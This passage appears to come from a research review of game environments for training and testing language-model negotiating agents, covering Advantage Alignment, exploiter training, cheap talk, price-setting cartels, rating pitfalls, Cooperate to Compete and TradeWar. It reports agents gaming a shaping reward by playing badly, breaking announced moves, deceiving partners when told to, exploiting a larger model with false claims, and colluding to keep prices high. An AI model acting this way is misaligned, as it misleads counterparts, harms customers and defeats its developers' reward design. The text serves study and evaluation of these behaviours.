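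The researchers then trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with Advantage Alignment. They calculated advantages by comparing games that began from the same random seed. In half the games, the agent played against an older version of itself. The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split over eight training runs. "Greedy" agents trained on their own reward and "cooperative" agents on the sum of both players' rewards.

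| First agent | Second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Training on the summed reward works best if every agent does it, but a greedy agent can exploit an agent trained this way. Advantage Alignment gives up some of the joint gain to protect against this. It also takes some advantage of partners who always cooperate, including in Split No-Comm, where it scored 134 to a fixed cooperator's 102.7.

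The average of 41.6 includes two runs, out of eight, that collapsed into greedy play. If those two scored 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, close to the maximum. In the failed runs, the probabilities used to generate text no longer matched those used in training, which led to bad updates, language drift and malformed answers. Three runs with another model, Olmo 3, all broke down under the same settings, so the method isn't yet reliable.

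In three-run tests that removed parts of the method, the shaping term was essential in every game. Without it, the score fell from 2.96 to 1.0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and from 41.3 to 29.0 in Trust-and-Split. Removing older opponents ruined results only in Split No-Comm, and removing the same-seed comparison ruined them only in Trust-and-Split. When β was too large, agents learned to raise the shaping term by doing badly themselves, because the product of S and A₂ is positive when both are negative.

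Telling the untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the other two games, where it is harder to tell what counts as defection.

### Agents trained to exploit

A stricter test is to freeze an agent and train another to get as much as possible out of it. Piche and colleagues first did this in Trust-and-Split by training a seven-billion-parameter model against the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one. In one trick, the learner claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and asked for less. A learner also came to exploit GPT-5 nano after about 150 steps, though the researchers ran that test only once.

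New learners trained against frozen Advantage Alignment agents found no such weakness and learned to cooperate, on average over eight runs. This is better evidence of robustness than the results against greedy agents, because the learners could adapt to their opponents. But they all used the same ordinary training method, and a person or a stronger model might find weaknesses they missed.

### Cheap talk and broken announcements

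Game theorists use the term cheap talk for non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) took four language models of seven to nine billion parameters and, without further training, had them play the Prisoner's Dilemma and three related games, with and without a one-sentence message before each move. Across 19,200 ten-round pairings, a player switched its action in 63.8% of rounds without messages and 18.9% with them. Messages also increased cooperation and raised average payoffs by 0.4 to 1.0 points per round, depending on the game.

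Most of that drop came from two models, Qwen and Granite. Without messages, they switched between cooperating and defecting in more than 90% of rounds, often cooperating together in one round and defecting together in the next. They did this even in a game where cooperating was always better. Messages reduced switching by 83 percentage points in Qwen and 74 in Granite, but by only 14.5 in Gemma and 8.3 in Falcon. Messages increased switching in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, all five of which were framed as social or team situations.

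The content of the message explained only part of the benefit. When the researchers replayed Qwen's decisions, its partner's real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 points, and unrelated text reduced it by 7.4. Some of the benefit may therefore come from breaking up a repetitive prompt.

*When Agents Lie*, the study that recorded models' private plans, also measured how often the models make the moves they announce. In each of ten rounds, five models write a plan, announce a move in turn, and then act. One of the games is the Diner's Dilemma, in which the models split a restaurant bill equally. Each gains by ordering the expensive meal, but all do better if everyone orders the cheap one.

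No model was consistently honest or dishonest across games. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in one game and broke 61.9% in another, while GPT-5.2 broke between 15.3% and 96.7%. Breaking an announcement wasn't always selfish. In the Diner's Dilemma, groups of Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.4% of their announcements by promising expensive meals and then ordering cheap ones, which earned them 2.99 points each. GPT-5.2 broke nearly as many but ordered expensive meals and earned 2.00.

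Honesty could also improve without any gain in cooperation. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both at first announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round, both truthfully announced expensive meals. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but they still earned 2.00.

Llama did badly in mixed groups because it tended to act as if the others' announcements were binding. When one Llama played with four Claudes, it averaged 0.02 points and they averaged 2.62. It did slightly worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. A negotiator that learns to trust its training partners' promises could be exploited in the same way by partners that don't consider their own promises binding. The models' private plans may not reflect how they reach decisions, but the payoff gaps don't depend on those plans.

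### When cooperation hurts the customers

The scores in these games cover only the players, so they leave out any harm that cooperation does to others. If two shops cooperate by keeping prices high, for example, their customers pay more. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained small language models with GRPO to set prices in a two-firm market where the cheaper firm attracts more customers.

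High prices alone don't prove that firms are colluding, because a firm may just be bad at pricing. In a cartel, rivals punish a firm that undercuts them, to make undercutting unprofitable. To test for such punishment, the researchers copied a running market, forced one firm in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and compared its rival's reaction with the rival's behaviour in the original. The table shows one run for each kind of training, tested with two copies of the trained 0.6-billion-parameter model.

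| Rival during training | Price between copies | Response to a 10% cut | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Near the competitive price | None | Unclear |
| One that copies its last price | Twice the cost | None | Yes |
| One that often undercuts | Twice the cost | Matches it in full | No |

In both of the last two rows, customers paid about 36% more than under competition, and the firms earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. Only the pair in the last row enforced the higher prices. The model in the second row had learned to avoid provoking a rival that matched its price cuts, but it never learned to match cuts itself.

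Enforcement was also weak. Of nine runs against the undercutting rival, seven produced copies that kept prices high, but only four of those seven made a 10% cut unprofitable. Cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the rival matched them.

The best reply to the undercutting rival was a costly price war, which would have stopped the undercutting for ten periods. No language model discovered this unaided. The main model tried a price war between 5 and 23 times in about 40,000 chances per run, too few to learn from. When the researchers replaced one response in ten with a price war and trained the model as if it had made that choice itself, it learned to wage price wars in all four runs, but in three of them it did so mostly in situations like those where it had been forced to.

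Models' written reasoning about punishment poorly predicts whether they carry it out. Several untrained models mentioned price wars or retaliation in their reasoning, but of these only GPT-5.2 retaliated, and it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

Matching a rival's price cuts is tit-for-tat, the behaviour that Advantage Alignment is meant to teach. Nobody in these studies used the method to train competing sellers, but it could plausibly make them better at keeping prices high. Subtracting customers' losses from the reward would remove the incentive to keep prices high, though a company training its own seller would have little reason to do so.

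## How the environments compare

The table compares six of the environments. The last column shows how researchers have usually filled the other seats in training, since a game's rules don't determine this.

| Environment | Players | Payoffs | Hidden information | Communication | Do promises bind? | Length of play | Human data | Usual training opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | 2 | Zero-sum | The opponent's pieces | None | No promises | Often hundreds of moves | Not needed | Copies of itself |
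| No-press Diplomacy | 7 | Fixed total, with alliances | Others' current orders | Orders only | No | Several game years | About 156,000 games | Copies of itself, or frozen imitators of people |
| Full-press Diplomacy | 7 | Fixed total, with alliances | Others' current orders and private talks | Free private messages | No | Several game years, with talks before each move | About 40,000 games with messages | Copies of itself without messages, or language models |
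| Deal or No Deal | 2 | Mixed-motive | The partner's values | Free text | Only the final split | About 7 turns | 5,808 conversations | A frozen imitator of people, or copies of itself |
| CaSiNo | 2 | Mixed-motive | The partner's priorities | Free text | Only the accepted deal | About 12 messages | 1,030 conversations | None built in; needs a simulated partner |
| Buyer-seller bargaining | 2 | Zero-sum, apart from the risk of no deal | The other side's price limit | Offers and free text | Only the accepted price | Often up to ten rounds | Rarely used | A frozen language model |

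Training can reinforce a skill only if using it changes the score. Stratego rewards working out the opponent's hidden pieces and misleading the opponent about one's own, but not persuasion or compromise. No-press Diplomacy rewards choosing allies well and reading their intentions from their orders. Full-press Diplomacy can also reward persuasion, but only weakly, because a strong tactician such as Cicero can win while being less persuasive than people.

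The other three environments have only two players, so there is nobody to form an alliance against. Deal or No Deal rewards finding out what a partner wants and proposing a good trade. In CaSiNo, people can discuss their reasons for wanting items, but an invented reason earns as many points as a true one. Haggling over a single price rewards patience and a good guess at the other side's limit, but it can't reward finding a better trade.

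An agent selling to several buyers must also learn to choose whom to bargain with. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller that faces three buyers with hidden budgets. In one game, the untrained seller accepted $19.00 for an item that had cost it $18.75 and never approached another buyer who could have paid $40.11.

### Choosing an environment

Stratego suits a test of bluffing because the program records each piece's identity and can compare it with what a move suggested. But Stratego covers only bluffs made through moves. Price bargaining is better for testing spoken bluffs because the program records each side's limit and can check whether a buyer who claims to have reached their limit is lying.

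Diplomacy is the natural choice for alliance building. A developer can run the same agent against the same opponents with and without messages, and use the difference in score to measure how much the messages helped. If the agent does well in both conditions, its success may come mostly from tactics.

Deal or No Deal is an exact test of whether an agent finds joint gains, and it takes little compute to run. Contracts with several terms offer more room for trades. CaSiNo is less suitable because trading well adds few points. In all three, the builder should report the joint score as well as the agent's own.

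Keeping promises is the hardest skill to test. In the two-player bargaining tasks, the program carries out whatever the players agreed, so an agent can't break a deal. In Diplomacy it can, but the game must last long enough for betrayal to have consequences. Suppose an agent gains 4 points at once by breaking a promise, then loses 1 point in every later round because its partner distrusts it. Keeping the promise gives a higher score only if more than four later rounds remain. The builder also needs to check whether the agent was able to do what it promised, or an invalid order will look like a betrayal.

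### Why scores depend on the opponents

An agent's score in any of these games depends on its opponents. Gray and colleagues compared their Diplomacy agent SearchBot with BRBot, which plays the best reply to a model that imitates people. Against six copies of the older program DipNet, one BRBot scored 67.3% and one SearchBot scored 51.1%. But one SearchBot scored 17.2% against six BRBots, while one BRBot scored 11.1% against six SearchBots. Testing only against DipNet would have favoured BRBot, even though SearchBot did better when the two played each other.

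Results also depend on the scoring rule. SearchBot scored 26.6% against people, mostly in games where the survivors of a draw shared the points equally. Under sum-of-squares scoring, it would have scored 30.9% in the same games. Neither figure is directly comparable with Diplodocus's 27%, which came from games with different people.

Sometimes no ranking is correct. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. The Elo system, which many studies use, gives every player one number and predicts that a player rated d points higher wins with probability

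1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

If each pair meets equally often, all three get the same rating, and Elo predicts 50% for every match. If instead 80% of the games are between A and B, with 10% for each of the other pairs, A's rating settles about 119 points above B's, with C's halfway between them. Elo then predicts that A will beat C 58% of the time, but A actually loses 70% of those games. If B and C had met most often, B would have had the highest rating.

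*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that long-run ratings depend on the schedule in this way whenever one number per player can't account for the results. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) shows that one number per player is enough exactly when the values of log[p/(1 − p)] add up to zero around every cycle of players, where p is the probability that each player beats the next. In the example, they add up to about 2.5.

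*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that near-copies of an agent can also distort the ratings. If A beats B and B beats C, adding copies of B to the pool raises A's rating and lowers C's.

Such cycles occur even among very strong players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest public Go program. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, mainly by getting it to lose a large ring of stones. The new program loses to human amateurs, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

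### What each kind of test can reveal

A rating within one pool shows which agent does best on average against that pool. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had ten language models play 22 social games against each other and rated them on the 18 competitive ones. A 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 had the lowest overall rating but came first in three of the games. Ratings can also differ by role. In Resistance, where hidden spies sabotage a team's missions, GPT-5-mini was the best model at playing for the team (a rating of 1296) but only average as a spy (1076). Publishing the result of every pairing alongside the ratings would let readers see such differences and any cycles.

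Cross-play tests whether agents from different training runs can work together. The two DORA runs in Diplomacy could not, but language models may have less trouble. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 out of 25 at Hanabi with copies of itself, and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini generally scored between the two. Perhaps models that learned from similar human writing already share many conventions, but two models are too few to tell.

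Tests with held-out opponents show whether an agent's skill extends beyond the opponents it trained with. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), a study of game strategies developed by language models, used five opponents during development and kept five for testing, and found signs of overfitting in some strategies. The result of such a test also depends on how different the held-out opponents are, as it did for one of Tabacof and Joglekar's contract sellers.

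A trained exploiter looks for an agent's worst case. Exploitability is the average amount that players could gain if each switched to its best reply while the others kept their policies:

e(π) = (1/N) · Σ [max uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π)],

where N is the number of players and the maximum is over player i's alternative policies πᵢ′. In matching pennies, suppose the player who wants the coins to match shows heads 60% of the time and the other shows heads half the time. The other player could gain 0.2 by always showing tails, and the first could gain nothing, so the exploitability is 0.1.

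*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) calculates exact best replies in this way. That is impossible in the largest games, so researchers train an agent to exploit a frozen one. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) suggests also measuring how much training the exploiter needs, since a stronger agent should take longer to exploit.

An agent can be exploitable even when an attempt to exploit it fails. When Bakhtin and colleagues attacked their two-player Diplomacy agent with a standard learning method, the exploiter won 77.0% of the time. Another exploiter, which started from the agent's own networks, won 90.5%. Two top players failed to exploit SearchBot, but a trained exploiter scored at least 42% against a faster, weaker program that imitated it. SearchBot itself is probably harder to exploit.

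Low exploitability is also a poor goal in a mixed-motive game. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, has an exploitability of zero.

Games with people are the only direct test of whether people understand an agent, trust it and want to deal with it again. They also let opponents adapt to the agent, as Pim Niemeijer could against Ataraxos. But they are slow, and the results depend on who takes part, what they are paid for and whether they know they are playing a program.

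### Cooperate to Compete: conquest with negotiation

O'Neill and colleagues designed Cooperate to Compete, a simplified version of the board game Risk, to make negotiation matter more than tactical calculation. Four players fight over 12 territories. Ten are grouped into four regions, and the other two control the diagonal routes across the map. Each player's secret objective is to control two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to do so wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border.

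On each turn, a player adds troops to one territory and can attack neighbours, with dice deciding the result. The player can also open one private conversation of up to eight messages, and place up to two extra troops on other players' territories. It can't use those extra troops itself, but it can offer them in deals, which aren't binding.

The researchers recruited 40 people from their university to play 82 games, each against three language models from a pool of six. Models then played from the same starting positions. The table compares the people's results with the pool's average and with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model.

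| Measure | People | Average of the pool | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counter-offer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops given per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of troops received per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

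People bargained harder than the models and gave away much less. They promised troops in about one in 16 deals, while Gemini did so in about one in two. Gemini still won as often as people did, so players can do well without bargaining hard. The paper's abstract calls people significantly less reliable than the models, but only the difference from Gemini was significant. The gap of about five points between people and the pool of models could easily be due to chance.

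O'Neill and colleagues then changed one agent's instructions and tested it from 162 starting positions. It won 22.2% of games with the ordinary instructions and 12.3% without negotiation, which shows that talking helps in this game. Restricting it to one negotiating partner lowered its win rate to 16.7%, though that drop was not significant. Telling it to make more ambitious demands raised its win rate to 30.9%, as did telling it to seek more troops from others.

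Telling the agent to deceive others when necessary worked about as well, with a win rate of 32.7%. Deception appeared in 83.0% of its negotiations, up from 21.1%, according to GPT-5.2, which judged them partly from the agent's private reasoning. The agent kept 62.2% of its agreements, down from 70.6%. Its opponents were all language models, and people might be quicker to punish deception.

Cooperate to Compete is useful for measuring whether agents keep promises, but rewarding agents only for winning would probably teach them to deceive. The researchers suggest testing penalties for breaking deals, such as a loss of troops. They have not yet trained agents on the game, and they warn that self-play may not prepare an agent for opponents with different goals and weaknesses.

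### TradeWar: deals that take effect

In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), by contrast, the program carries out every valid deal that both sides sign, and the players learn only later what the deal was worth. The game simulates six countries over five years, with negotiations once a year and trade settled every quarter. Two countries can agree to change a tariff or the share of an import that one buys from the other. If an importer promises one supplier 30% of its market, the other suppliers divide the remaining 70% in proportion to their previous shares, so a deal between two countries also affects the rest.

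In TradeWar, a signed deal may not be fulfilled in full. If an exporter can produce 100 units and two importers with equal priority each order 80, the program gives each importer 50. Diplomacy and Cooperate to Compete let an agent break its word on purpose, while TradeWar tests whether an agent makes deals that can be fulfilled and are worth having.

Each country's score, from 0 to 100, combines economic growth, unemployment, inflation, trade balance and progress towards import and export targets. The researchers compared five kinds of agent in 100 games, with each kind controlling three of the six countries. Three of the five kinds were language-model agents, all using GPT-4o-mini. One had only a prompt, another also remembered earlier events in the game, and the third, TACTIC, tracked its partners and learned from the results of past deals by updating stored notes rather than the model's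 weights.

| Agent | Proposals accepted | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 15% | 38.4 |
| Hand-written rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| Language model with a prompt | 75% | 57.1 |
| Language model with memory | 80% | 60.2 |
| TACTIC | 85% | 68.8 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the agreement rate is a poor guide to a deal's eventual value, but their results support this only in part. The five agents rank in the same order on both agreement rate and score, but the gaps in agreement rate are a poor guide to the gaps in score. The prompted model's agreement rate was 40 percentage points higher than the hand-written rules', and its score was 10.2 points higher. TACTIC's agreement rate was only 10 percentage points higher than the prompted model's, but its score was 11.7 points higher.

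TACTIC also improved over 20 consecutive games, with its average score rising from 58.2 in the first three to 73.2 in the last three. A version that kept no lessons between games reached 65.2. But TACTIC faced the same prompted model in the same role throughout, so some of what it learned may apply only to that opponent. In the 100-game comparison, TACTIC did better than the agent with memory when playing the random agent and the prompted model, but slightly worse when playing the hand-written rules (63.1 versus 65.4).
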